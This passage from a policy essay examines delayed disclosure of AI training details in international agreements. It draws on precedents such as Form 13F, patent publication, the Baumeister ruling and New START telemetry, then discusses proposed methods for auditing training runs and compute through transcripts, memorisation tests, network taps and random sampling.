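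*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests studying these nuclear rules as a precedent for protecting especially risky AI methods. If a government adopted similar rules, a developer might commit a crime by giving its training records to a foreign verifier. The agreement would then need an explicit exception in domestic law.

### Secrets may leak before the lag ends

Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's intelligence review group, argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets no longer last as long as these rules assume. He is writing about intelligence agencies, not AI companies. In Just Security, he gives three reasons. Computers and the internet make secrets easier to copy and to piece together from small clues. Agencies rely on technical staff who may move between employers and have little sympathy for secrecy. And modern surveillance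 involves breaking into ordinary commercial systems, where other people may notice.

Swire's first two reasons also apply to AI companies. A manager at a large Silicon Valley company told him that over 90% of its employees would call Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, a whistleblower. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies called Snowden that. AI companies recruit from the same technical culture as Silicon Valley, and their staff often move to direct competitors.

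If a secret is likely to leak anyway, its owner loses less by agreeing to disclose it later. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a training secret's expected value halves every 4.8 months because others supersede or rediscover it. Adding leaks that would on their own halve that value every 24 months shortens the half-life only to 4 months. Leaks matter much more for a secret that would otherwise last indefinitely. If half of the remaining secrets of this kind leaked every five years, only about 3% would still be secret after 25 years.

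These leak rates are invented, and Swire doesn't measure a real one. His best-known example is the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. We can't infer how long a typical secret lasts from known leaks, just as we can't from the AI secrets that rivals have matched. The theft also shows that information can still do harm after it leaks. Foreign intelligence services could use those records for decades, and publishing them now would expose them to many more people.

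### Are algorithmic secrets decisive?

Aschenbrenner thinks that methods will matter more than chips in the competition between the United States and China. He estimates that better methods improve efficiency about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. Until a few years ago, researchers published most of these gains, so everyone shared them. The leading companies have now stopped publishing, so he expects the gains to stay with whoever makes them. He thinks American companies could be years ahead if they guarded their secrets properly, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

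He also expected developers to run short of useful text for training. After that, more chips alone wouldn't produce a better model, and progress would depend on new ideas such as reinforcement learning. A country without those ideas would be stuck however many chips it had.

Ideas that are quick to explain leak easily, but Aschenbrenner thinks companies can protect them. Only a few dozen people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough, and security staff could vet and monitor those people. He compares the laboratories to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. He accepts that security would slow research, but would rather have 90% of the speed and keep the results than have rivals steal everything. He also wants a lead of one or two years, because one or two months would leave no time to make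 very powerful AI safe.

The case against guarding these secrets is based on the importance of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that computing power is the main determinant of AI performance and compares chips with the material for nuclear weapons. Mertens and colleagues' results for the best models also suggest that computing power matters most. If so, a leader that controls the chips can lose many of its secrets and still stay ahead.

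Keeping these details secret may also be hopeless. Confidentiality agreements can cover a particular document, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that they don't stop researchers from taking their general expertise to a new employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more, but California, where most of the leading laboratories are, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

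Strict secrecy would do harm too, because researchers would share less. At the highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, teams work in separate, isolated buildings. A researcher who needed to know how a training recipe depends on the data wouldn't know whom to ask. A country that leads because its researchers exchange ideas quickly could lose more from such rules than from espionage.

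Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. Reinforcement learning produced the next big advance, as Aschenbrenner expected. But DeepSeek seems to have matched it largely through its own work, so better security at OpenAI might not have stopped it. The findings of Mertens and colleagues support the critics less than their result on chips suggests, because they also found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains was specific to particular companies. They infer that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

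The dispute matters for delayed disclosure because disclosure limits how far ahead a developer's methods can stay. If a laboratory is three years ahead and discloses its methods after 12 months, its lead over the recipient falls to about a year, plus the time the recipient needs to put them to use. If the recipient would have found the same methods within four months anyway, the laboratory loses very little by disclosing them.

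The critics are most convincing about ideas that a researcher can explain in an hour. A full training record also contains datasets, settings and failed experiments, which are harder for someone to pass on after changing jobs. Even a developer that expects its main ideas to become common knowledge soon could have good reason to keep the rest of the record secret for longer.

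## Existing rules that protect secrets by delaying disclosure

Lawmakers and treaty negotiators have often had to decide how long others may keep information secret. American investment managers reveal their share holdings 45 days after each quarter ends. Patent offices publish applications after 18 months. The European Union's highest court presumes that business information is out of date after five years. The United States and Russia used to exchange recordings of the previous year's missile tests. Economists have studied the first two rules and shown how much a secret can still be worth when the delay ends.

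### Fund managers' share holdings

Anyone who manages at least $100 million of American-listed shares must report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, on Form 13F. The report is due within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the SEC publishes it. Managers dislike this because a list of holdings reveals research they paid for. If others learn what a manager is buying before the manager has finished, they can also buy and push up the price.

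The real lag is often longer than 45 days. A share bought on 1 January first appears in the report due in mid-May, four and a half months later, and a share bought in February and sold in March never appears.

Congress passed the reporting law in 1975 and let the SEC choose the deadline. The 45-day deadline seems to reflect the time managers needed to compile their lists from paper records, not an estimate of how quickly a trading idea loses its value. In 2013 the New York Stock Exchange's owner and two associations that represent listed companies argued that computers had made the long wait unnecessary and asked the SEC to cut the deadline to two business days, but the SEC kept it at 45 days.

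Several studies have tested what an imitator can gain by copying disclosed holdings. In *Copycat Funds*, Frank, Poterba, Shackelford and Shoven (2004) took a small sample of expensive American mutual funds from the 1990s and calculated what an imitator would have earned by buying each fund's holdings as soon as they became public. (Mutual funds report under a separate rule, which at the time required them to list their holdings only twice a year.) Before expenses, the original funds did significantly better than the copies, so the delay gave them some protection. After expenses, the copies did about as well and possibly better, because an imitator doesn't pay for research. A laboratory that read a rival's old training records would likewise save money by skipping experiments that had failed for the rival.

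Verbeek and Wang (2013) reached a similar result in *Better than the Original?* and found that copying became more successful after 2004, when the SEC made mutual funds report every quarter. Agarwal, Mullally, Tang and Yang (2015) found in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* that funds that relied most on private information did worse after the same change.

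Copying an investor can be profitable even after a delay. Martin and Puthenpurackal (2008), in *Imitation Is the Sincerest Form of Flattery*, calculated that someone who copied the investments of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, in the month after each disclosure would have beaten the American stock market by nearly 11 percentage points a year between 1976 and 2006. Buffett holds shares for years, so a delay of a few months matters little. He is also the most famous investor of his time, and copying an average manager would have produced much weaker returns.

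The most direct evidence that disclosure harms the holder of a secret comes from hedge funds. *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance* (Shi, 2017) compared funds that had begun to file Form 13F with funds that didn't file. The filers' performance dropped after they started, and their returns moved more closely with those of other hedge funds, as expected if others were copying them. Funds usually cross the $100 million filing threshold after a good run, so some decline would be natural, but Shi argues that this doesn't explain the drop.

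A manager who thinks 45 days is too short can ask the SEC to keep particular holdings confidential for up to a year, and may leave them out of the public report while the SEC considers the request. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang, Tang and Yang, 2013) studied these holdings using amended reports from 1999 to 2007, which managers filed once confidentiality ended. The hidden holdings did unusually well for up to 12 months, and managers took longer to build them up than their other positions. Many were in companies that the public knew little about or that faced an event such as a takeover. *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?* (Aragon, Hertzel and Shi, 2013) also found that confidential holdings earned abnormally high returns while they stayed hidden.

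The 45-day rule works tolerably for most holdings, partly because managers can get an exemption for the ones that disclosure would hurt most. Berkshire used the exemption in 2023 while it was buying shares in the insurer Chubb. Chubb's share price jumped when Berkshire revealed the stake, by then worth $6.7 billion, in May 2024. An AI agreement could copy the exemption, with a short lag for most training details and a longer one on request. But a developer that had trained on prohibited data would also ask for the longer lag, and someone would have to examine the details to refuse the request.

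Congress expected the SEC to use the reports to supervise the markets, but in 2010 the SEC's inspector general found that no office regularly reviewed them. The reports are also weaker as a check on fraud because everyone knows the reporting date. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, told clients that he sold his shares and moved into government debt before each quarter ended, which gave him an excuse for reporting almost nothing. A verifier that received a snapshot of a data centre on a fixed day each quarter would have the same problem.

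### Patent applications

An inventor who applies for a patent describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. The patent office keeps the application confidential at first and normally publishes it 18 months after the first filing, whether or not it has decided to grant the patent.

The 18-month delay before patent applications are published comes mostly from the patent system's own timetable. Under an international convention of 1883, an inventor who files in one country has 12 months to file in others and keep the original filing date. The remaining six months give patent offices time to search for earlier inventions and prepare the text. The delay was not chosen to match how quickly inventions lose their value, and it is the same for a drug that will sell for decades as for a telephone part that will be obsolete in three years.

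In the United States the rule was also a political compromise. Until 2000, American applications stayed secret until the office granted a patent, which could take many years. Some applicants deliberately prolonged the process, then surprised with a patent an industry that had already adopted the idea. Publishing applications before the grant made this much harder. But independent inventors feared that large companies would copy them before they had a patent, so Congress let applicants opt out if they didn't seek protection abroad. *Disclosing Patents' Secrets* (Graham and Hegde, 2015) found that the great majority of those who could have opted out chose publication anyway.

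Inventions clearly keep some of their value to others beyond the 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studied the American change of law, which brought publication forward by about two years for most American patents, by comparing those patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change did not affect. Later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner than before, and there were signs that companies wasted less effort on duplicate research. *The Innovation Consequences of Mandatory Patent Disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) found that companies whose rivals had to reveal more became more innovative, while those that had to reveal more themselves became less so.

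Patents are weak evidence that technical secrets can safely be disclosed after a year or two. Inventors accept publication because a patent gives them about 20 years in which nobody else may use the invention without permission. A developer that disclosed its training recipe to a foreign government would get no such right. Even if it had one, it couldn't enforce it, because a rival can use a recipe inside its own data centre without anyone outside noticing.

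An applicant can also withdraw a patent application before publication and keep the invention as a trade secret. This is harmless when the purpose is to spread knowledge, but in an arms-control agreement it would let a violator withdraw incriminating records before they were disclosed.

If an American defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would endanger national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and renew the order every year. More than 5,000 such orders are in force, and some inventions are never published. Patents normally require disclosure, but this exception has no fixed end, and the government that benefits from the secrecy decides which inventions it covers.

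### Old files at a financial regulator

The European rule comes from a court case that followed a fraud. Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that turned out to be a pyramid scheme and went bankrupt in 2005. He asked BaFin, the German financial regulator, for its files on the company, including audit reports and internal correspondence. BaFin refused because European law required it to keep supervisory information confidential, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

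In its 2018 judgment in *Baumeister* (case C-15/16), the court held that information in a regulator's files is confidential only if it isn't public and its release would probably harm the company that supplied it, somebody else or the system of supervision. The information must still be secret when the regulator decides on the request, however sensitive it was when the company supplied it. Business information that is at least five years old is normally presumed to be no longer secret, but a company can rebut this presumption by showing that a particular piece of information is still essential to its own commercial position or a third party's.

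The five-year period doesn't apply to information that is confidential for another reason. BaFin could still refuse to reveal how it chooses companies to inspect or what it looks for, because fraudsters could use this information even if the company's figures were old. Information also doesn't become public automatically after five years, because somebody has to ask for it.

Of the four rules, this one comes closest to a lag based on how secrets age. The court gave the passage of time as the reason for the presumption, but it took the five-year figure from competition law without measuring anything. The European Commission had long presumed that turnover, sales and market shares more than five years old were no longer confidential. Five years is a plausible round number for sales figures, but neither the court nor the Commission had training recipes in mind. Studies of whether the presumption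 harms companies are hard to find.

Applied to AI in October 2026, a five-year presumption would open the records of models trained before October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The burden of proof is more useful than the five-year period, because a developer that wanted to withhold something past the normal date would have to identify it and explain why it was still essential, which might discourage blanket claims of secrecy. The explanation would reveal which old methods the developer still depended on, so it would have to go to somebody other than the rival. A company in a European dispute can make its case to a regulator and then to a judge, but the United States and China have no court above them that both would trust with such an explanation.

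The ruling also did little for supervision itself, because BaFin already had the files. The five-year presumption only determines when outsiders such as Baumeister may read them. A regulator with authority over a company can get prompt access while the public waits. Rival states have no such regulator, so they would have to use delayed disclosure without one or first agree to create one.

### Recordings of missile tests

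A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements of its acceleration, temperatures and the moments when its stages separate. Engineers on the ground use these measurements, called telemetry, to judge how well the missile works, and a foreign government could use them the same way.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to share telemetry from missile tests under the START treaty of 1991, where it helped to check limits on how much weight each type of missile could carry. According to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, both sides agreed to exchange recordings of all their flight tests and, with some exceptions, not to block each other's reception of the signals. The successor treaty, New START, came into force in 2011 and dropped the weight limits. The two governments kept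 a much smaller exchange for the sake of openness, though according to the fact sheet neither needed it to verify compliance.

Early each year, a joint body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed on how many of the previous year's launches to share recordings from. The number had to be the same for both sides and could not exceed five. Each side then chose which of its own launches to reveal, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The commission at first had to discuss the number within 65 days of the new year, but in October 2015 it extended this deadline to 120 days. Both sides had to hand over their recordings simultaneously, within 60 days of the commission's decision.

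The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, a series that runs from 2012 to 2019, had each side share recordings of one launch a year. The commission made the last of these decisions on 11 April 2019, so the recordings were due by 10 June. The other side could wait more than 17 months for data from a launch on the first day of 2018, but only a little over five months for data from one on the last day. The length of the delay came from the commission's calendar, not from a judgement about how long missile data stay sensitive.

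The delay also hid very little. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, a side considering a launch for the exchange had to announce the radio frequencies beforehand and broadcast without encryption. The other side could therefore record the signal during the flight if it had a receiver within range. Months later, it got a complete recording and the information needed to interpret it, such as which part of the signal represented which measurement.

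Both sides protected their real secrets by other means. Either side could leave a sensitive test out of the exchange and encrypt or otherwise block its signals. The exchange also excluded all data from the warhead section, and the recordings stopped at the command that separated that section from the rest of the missile.

These limits were the result of bargaining. Russia was testing new types of missile at the time, while the United States was mostly firing old ones, so a full exchange would have revealed more about Russia's plans. A critic in The Daily Signal complained that American negotiators had weakened the old system and then given way to Russia again by settling for a single launch. Settling for one launch did not make violations harder to catch, because New START had no rule that telemetry could check, but one launch picked by the owner is a poor sample of a missile programme. A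 leading AI developer would have the same reason as Russia to resist equal exchange, because its rival would gain more from seeing its newest methods than it would gain from seeing the rival's.

The parts of New START that did check compliance were much faster. If a missile left its launcher for maintenance, the owner had to report the change within five days. Each side also updated its figures within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, choose one of its deployed missiles and count the warheads on it.

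In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending New START. It stopped supplying data, and in June the United States withheld its own telemetry in response, as the Arms Control Association reported. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records that Russia refused to meet in 2024, so the two sides never agreed to share telemetry from any of their 2023 launches. The department couldn't certify that Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and suspected that Russia might have exceeded it slightly. It attributed this uncertainty to the loss of inspections, half-yearly figures and notifications, and didn't include telemetry among the missing measures that would have helped. The treaty's only permitted extension, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) dates to February 2021, ran out five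 years later.

This history shows that an inspected party can leave an agreement before its disclosures are due, a risk that is easy to overlook when delay is seen only as a way to protect secrets. With a 12-month lag, if a developer's government left an AI agreement, about a year of records would always remain unopened, probably the most interesting ones. A party that had recently broken the rules would have the strongest reason to leave before those records were opened.

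### Warhead declarations in escrow

Researchers have proposed having the inspected party commit to a declaration before revealing its contents. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) suggested this for countries reluctant to declare their nuclear warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) worked out a version for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*.

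The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of any disarmament process. Such a declaration would look like a list of targets to North Korea, and the United States would still have it if the talks collapsed. Under one proposal, North Korea would write the complete declaration but initially hand over only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. It would then reveal the entries one at a time as talks progressed, and inspectors would visit each site and compare what they found with the entry.

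Opening one entry must not reveal the others. Philippe and colleagues therefore divide a map of North Korea into a grid with lines about a mile apart, which gives 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites. Every point gets its own sealed entry, even if nothing is there. The fingerprints of neighbouring entries are combined in pairs, level by level, until a single fingerprint remains at the top. To open an entry, North Korea supplies the entry's text and a short chain of fingerprints that connects it to the top. The Americans can then confirm that the entry was in the original declaration without learning anything about the rest of the map.

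Each entry has layers too. The outer layer might give the type of site and whether it is active, while a deeper one gives the number of warheads and missiles and the quantities of plutonium and uranium. North Korea could reveal the outer layer early and keep the deeper one sealed until just before an inspection. It would also include a random number supplied by the other side, to prove that it prepared the entry only after that number existed.

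The fingerprint fixes what North Korea declared, but it can't show that the declaration was complete. If American satellites found a suspicious building, the Americans could give its coordinates to North Korea, which would have to reveal enough of its declaration to show whether it had listed a site there. Inspectors would go at once if the site was undeclared, while the detailed inspection of a declared site could be done later. A state that expected such challenges would take a considerable risk by leaving out any site that satellites might find.

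Who chooses the order also matters a lot. Random selection would make the Americans more confident, but North Korea might prefer to begin with sites the Americans already know about. It could then put a false entry last and hope the talks fail before anyone gets to it.

The escrow has no fixed lag, and it can protect even secrets that keep their value, such as the coordinates of a missile base, which are as useful to a bomber in year five as in year one. Delay helps because the relationship may improve and because each side makes its concessions in step with the other's. A similar arrangement could suit training details that stay valuable. A developer could commit to a complete record at the start, reveal the size and date of each training run, and disclose the recipe for a run only in response to a specific suspicion or a matching disclosure by the other side.

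The approach remains a proposal, though others have extended it. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could prove, without a treaty partner, that some of its missile silos are empty. The state would seal its declaration, and a public random number would then determine which silos are inspected by satellite. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose giving every warhead a digital passport and using mathematical proofs to show that the totals comply with a treaty while the confidential details stay sealed.

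### How governments chose the lags

| Arrangement | What stays secret at first | Lag | What mainly determined the lag | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | A manager's share holdings | 45 days after the quarter, up to a year longer on request | Administrative convenience, with exceptions for lasting secrets | Meant for supervision too, but mostly informs investors |
| Patent publication | How an invention works | 18 months | The filing timetable and, in the United States, a political compromise | Informs |
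| *Baumeister* | Business information in a regulator's files | Five years, unless the company shows lasting importance | A presumption about ageing, borrowed from competition law | Informs outsiders about past supervision |
| New START telemetry | Measurements from one missile test a year | About 5 to 17 months for launches in 2018 | The commission's calendar, while bargaining set the content | Informs |
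| Warhead escrow (proposed) | Locations and contents of nuclear sites | None fixed | The pace of negotiations | Catches false declarations |

None of these lags was set by measuring how fast the secret loses its value. Fixed dates are still reasonable, because they are easy to administer and leave little to argue about, and setting a separate lag for every share or invention would be impractical. But without such a measurement, an AI negotiator can't defend a 12-month lag by pointing out that patent applicants accept 18 months. Patent applicants also get an exclusive right in return, fund managers can ask for an exemption, and Russia could encrypt any test it didn't want to share.

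The working rules have also had little success at catching cheats. Form 13F is the only one of the four that lawmakers clearly meant to help with supervision, and for decades its regulator hardly looked at the reports. When negotiators wanted to catch violations, as in New START's inspections, they let inspectors choose what to inspect and see it promptly. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise bases its inspection deadlines on the verifier's need, which depends on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb.

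The rules also differ greatly in how they are enforced. An American manager who doesn't file Form 13F breaks the law, and a German regulator that ignores the Court of Justice will lose in a German court. The telemetry exchange, the closest precedent for a deal between rival states, had no comparable enforcement. It lasted while both governments wanted it, released one recording a year, and ended when one side stopped attending the meetings.

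## Auditing a training run after the fact

Delayed disclosure works only if evidence of a violation survives until the disclosure. If the developer gives the verifier a hash of its records when the run ends, the verifier can detect any later change to them.

A verifier could guess the contents of a short record from its hash. If the file contained only the number of chips the developer used, for example, the verifier could hash every plausible number until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals that number only when it discloses the file.

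A developer can still commit to false information, so the verifier needs records in which a lie causes a contradiction that the verifier can find later.

### A transcript of a very small training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each training run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order used, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

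Imagine a model with a single weight. It multiplies its input by that weight to predict an answer. According to the settings, the weight starts at 0, and each training step adds 0.1 × the error × the input. The full transcript might look like this:

| Step | Input | Correct answer | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.128 |
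| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1.913 |

In step 2, for instance, the model multiplies 2 by 0.2 and predicts 0.4. The correct answer is 4, so the error is 3.6 and the weight rises by 0.72.

Suppose the developer used a forbidden example in step 3, with an answer of 5 instead of 3, which produced a weight of 1.328. If the developer declares the harmless example but keeps the real checkpoint, a verifier who repeats step 3 from 0.920 gets 1.128 and sees the mismatch. If the developer also changes the checkpoint to 1.128, the mismatch moves to step 4, because the real run ended at 1.933. The developer can't change that final weight without changing the model it actually uses, so the false declaration must cause a mismatch at some step.

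The order of the data matters too. Swapping steps 3 and 4 would give a final weight of 2.003.

Real models have billions of weights or more, and thousands of steps may separate two checkpoints. But the verifier can pick a few segments, repeat only those and compare the results. The match will be approximate, because rounding varies slightly from run to run when chips work in parallel. Shavit took this method from earlier research on how to prove who trained a model.

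A transcript contains complete copies of the weights, so no developer would hand one to a rival. Under Shavit's proposal, the verifier at first gets only hashes. The developer later loads the transcript into an isolated group of chips that both sides trust. A program there checks the transcript against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and reports whether they passed.

### Connecting the transcript to the chips

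A consistent transcript could still describe a different run from the one that took place. To detect this, Shavit proposed building software into each chip that would, at random moments, copy the piece of the model then in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and record a hash of it. In the small example, a recorded weight of 0.920 would rule out any transcript in which the weight never takes that value. The moments have to be random because a developer who could predict them could load harmless weights just before each recording.

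Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips for recorded hashes and signs of tampering. Shavit estimated the work for a world with 10 million AI chips, each making a recording about once every ten days. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

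A developer could cheat by claiming that a recorded weight was a random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Shavit suggested that developers generate their starting weights with a public formula and commit to their settings and data before the run begins. At that stage nobody knows which weights the chips will record, so the developer can't make up a false account that matches them.

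He presented all this in 2023 as a list of problems for others to solve. Many chips already in use lacked the security features, and there was no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate. He also hoped for a method of checking transcripts that was provably hard to fool, but he didn't have one.

### Experiments from 2023

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested some checks on real transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used the published checkpoints and data order of three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

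Repeating every segment would be too expensive, because a government that did so for every developer would spend as much on computing as all of them together. Choi and colleagues therefore devised a test, based on memorisation, that needs little enough computing to run on every segment. A language model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than text it has never seen, and the difference is greatest at the first checkpoint after the training. If a developer claims that certain data produced a checkpoint, the verifier can test that checkpoint on 1% of the data and look for this difference. At this sampling rate, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

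One proposal is to calculate the order of the training data from a hash of the dataset. If the developer changes even one character, the whole order changes. This makes it very hard to design a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights.

The tests exposed records spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and claims to have used more data than the developer had. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because a verifier can't test whether a model has memorized text that the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of a different kind, the weights changed by an unusually large amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But they concede that a modest addition within a few segments could go undetected. This is a serious gap for a rule that bans particular data,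 since a dangerous collection of biological sequences might be a tiny part of a model's training data.

The method also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run, so the developer can't fix the order of the data beforehand. Reinforcement learning has become far more important since 2023. It was the central stage in turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1, and a verifier relying on the 2023 tools would have had its weakest evidence about that stage.

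Choi and colleagues found that the memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models they tested, which is encouraging, though frontier models are far bigger. In these experiments the verifier also saw all the data and weights, and they left the problem of keeping these secret to others.

### The MIRI draft

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya tries to design a verification system that doesn't need chips both sides trust. He doubts that rival states could ever agree on such a chip, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage one in ways nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He published the design as a draft to attract criticism, and expects experts to attack it on paper before anyone is ready to attack a working version in a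 laboratory.

The verifier would install network taps on the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. Each tap copies the passing traffic and computes hashes of it, and only the hashes leave the building. The inspected party keeps the traffic and a list of claims about which hashes belong to which jobs.

The inspected party has to be sure that the tap sends only the hashes. The tap's outgoing signal therefore passes through a glass splitter, which has no electronics to tamper with and gives both sides the same signal. The inspected party computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with those the tap sent. It also retransmits the signal with its own equipment, so that the verifier's device can't hide a message in the timing or the light.

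Later, the verifier names some of the hashes. The inspected party must bring the matching records to a sealed room inside its own facility, along with the information needed to repeat the computation. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for rule violations. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If the records pass, the verifier learns little beyond that fact.

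The design depends heavily on guards, cameras and inspections, because a hidden radio transmitter or an untapped cable would let the inspected party avoid the taps. Cankaya wants to install the system on existing AI hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally less than 1%.

He designed it mainly for finished models that answer requests. Training is harder to record. The chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit and tap only its outside connections, or record a random sample of the traffic inside. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one tap on these internal connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Sampling limits every later audit, because unrecorded traffic is lost unless the inspected party can reproduce it exactly.

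### How many records to open

If a fraction f of the records contain a violation and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 0.1% of the records are bad and the verifier checks 3,000 at random. Each record checked has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 3,000 are clean is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the violator. This result is the same for a million records or a trillion, provided the sample is a small part of the whole.

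The formula holds only if the verifier chooses at random, the inspected party can't predict the choice, and every violation is somewhere in the recorded traffic. A run in a hidden data centre has no chance of entering the sample. The check must also recognise every violation it meets. If it recognises only half of them, f is in effect half as large:

| Records checked | 1% bad, perfect check | 0.1% bad, perfect check | 0.1% bad, check catches half |
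|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A small percentage of requests can also be a large number. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen requests all complied with a rule, as many as 17 million a day could plausibly still break it. That might be tolerable for a rule about fraud but not for one about designing pathogens.

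Sampling is much less practical for training, where a record may be a long segment that takes a lot of compute to repeat. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer used forbidden data in ten of them. For a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the ten, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 segments, a quarter of the run. If only one segment were bad, the verifier would have to repeat 950. Sampling works well against a violation that extends through much of the run, such as training on undeclared data for weeks. For a short violation, the verifier needs a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment, such as the memorisation test, to decide which segments to repeat.

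### What the verifier gains by waiting

A verifier who keeps the hashes can return to the same records with better software. Suppose today's program detects half of all disguised violations, and next year's detects nearly all. Checking the same 3,000 records again would raise the chance of detection from 78% to almost 95%. A developer that disguises forbidden data has to evade today's tests and also guess what later tests will detect. Baker and colleagues think this could deter violations that take a long time, even if the violator knows the current checks are unreliable.

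Cryptography may also improve during the wait. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private data. They would remove the need for a sealed room, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day, enough for a useful sample from a model of that size. Nobody has worked out how to include a frontier model's exact rounding errors in such a proof.

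However, the inspected party might not allow the new software into the room. It needs some control over what runs there, because a malicious program could leak its secrets. One safeguard Cankaya mentions is to run only code that both sides have signed, but a developer with something to hide could then refuse to sign the test that would expose it. An agreement would have to settle at the start who approves new tests and on what grounds they may refuse.

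### What it costs to keep the records

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a running model's requests and answers would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of producing the answers. In one of their calculations, they assume a $90, two-terabyte drive that lasts a year, and they store each record for a month. Keeping the records for 12 months on the same assumptions would add about 0.2%.

That estimate doesn't cover training. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each, the drives would cost about $450,000 at the same price, not counting spare copies. A company that spends tens of millions on a run could afford this, but recording the traffic between its chips would cost far more. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would collect nearly 800 petabytes in a three-month run and need $35 million worth of drives.

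Privacy is a bigger obstacle to long storage than money. Users' conversations may include medical details or government secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their conversations. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the storage period could be short, "perhaps days", especially if the checks find no discrepancies. But the verifier can do nothing with a hash once the matching record is gone, so a developer that deletes its users' data after a week can't have that data checked by better software a year later.

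A partial solution is to keep only a sample of the records. The inspected party would commit to hashes of all its records, the verifier would pick some of the hashes blindly, and the inspected party would keep the matching records and delete the rest. With 3,000 records from each day, the verifier would still have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affected 0.1% of that day's traffic. But it couldn't take a larger sample if it became suspicious later, and the people whose conversations were in the sample would have less privacy than everyone else.

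A long archive is also a target for theft, because a complete training transcript holds the data, the recipe and the weights together, including many checkpoints the developer might otherwise have deleted. The verifier wants everything kept for a year, which conflicts with the developer's wish to leave as little as possible for a spy to find.

### Honest mistakes

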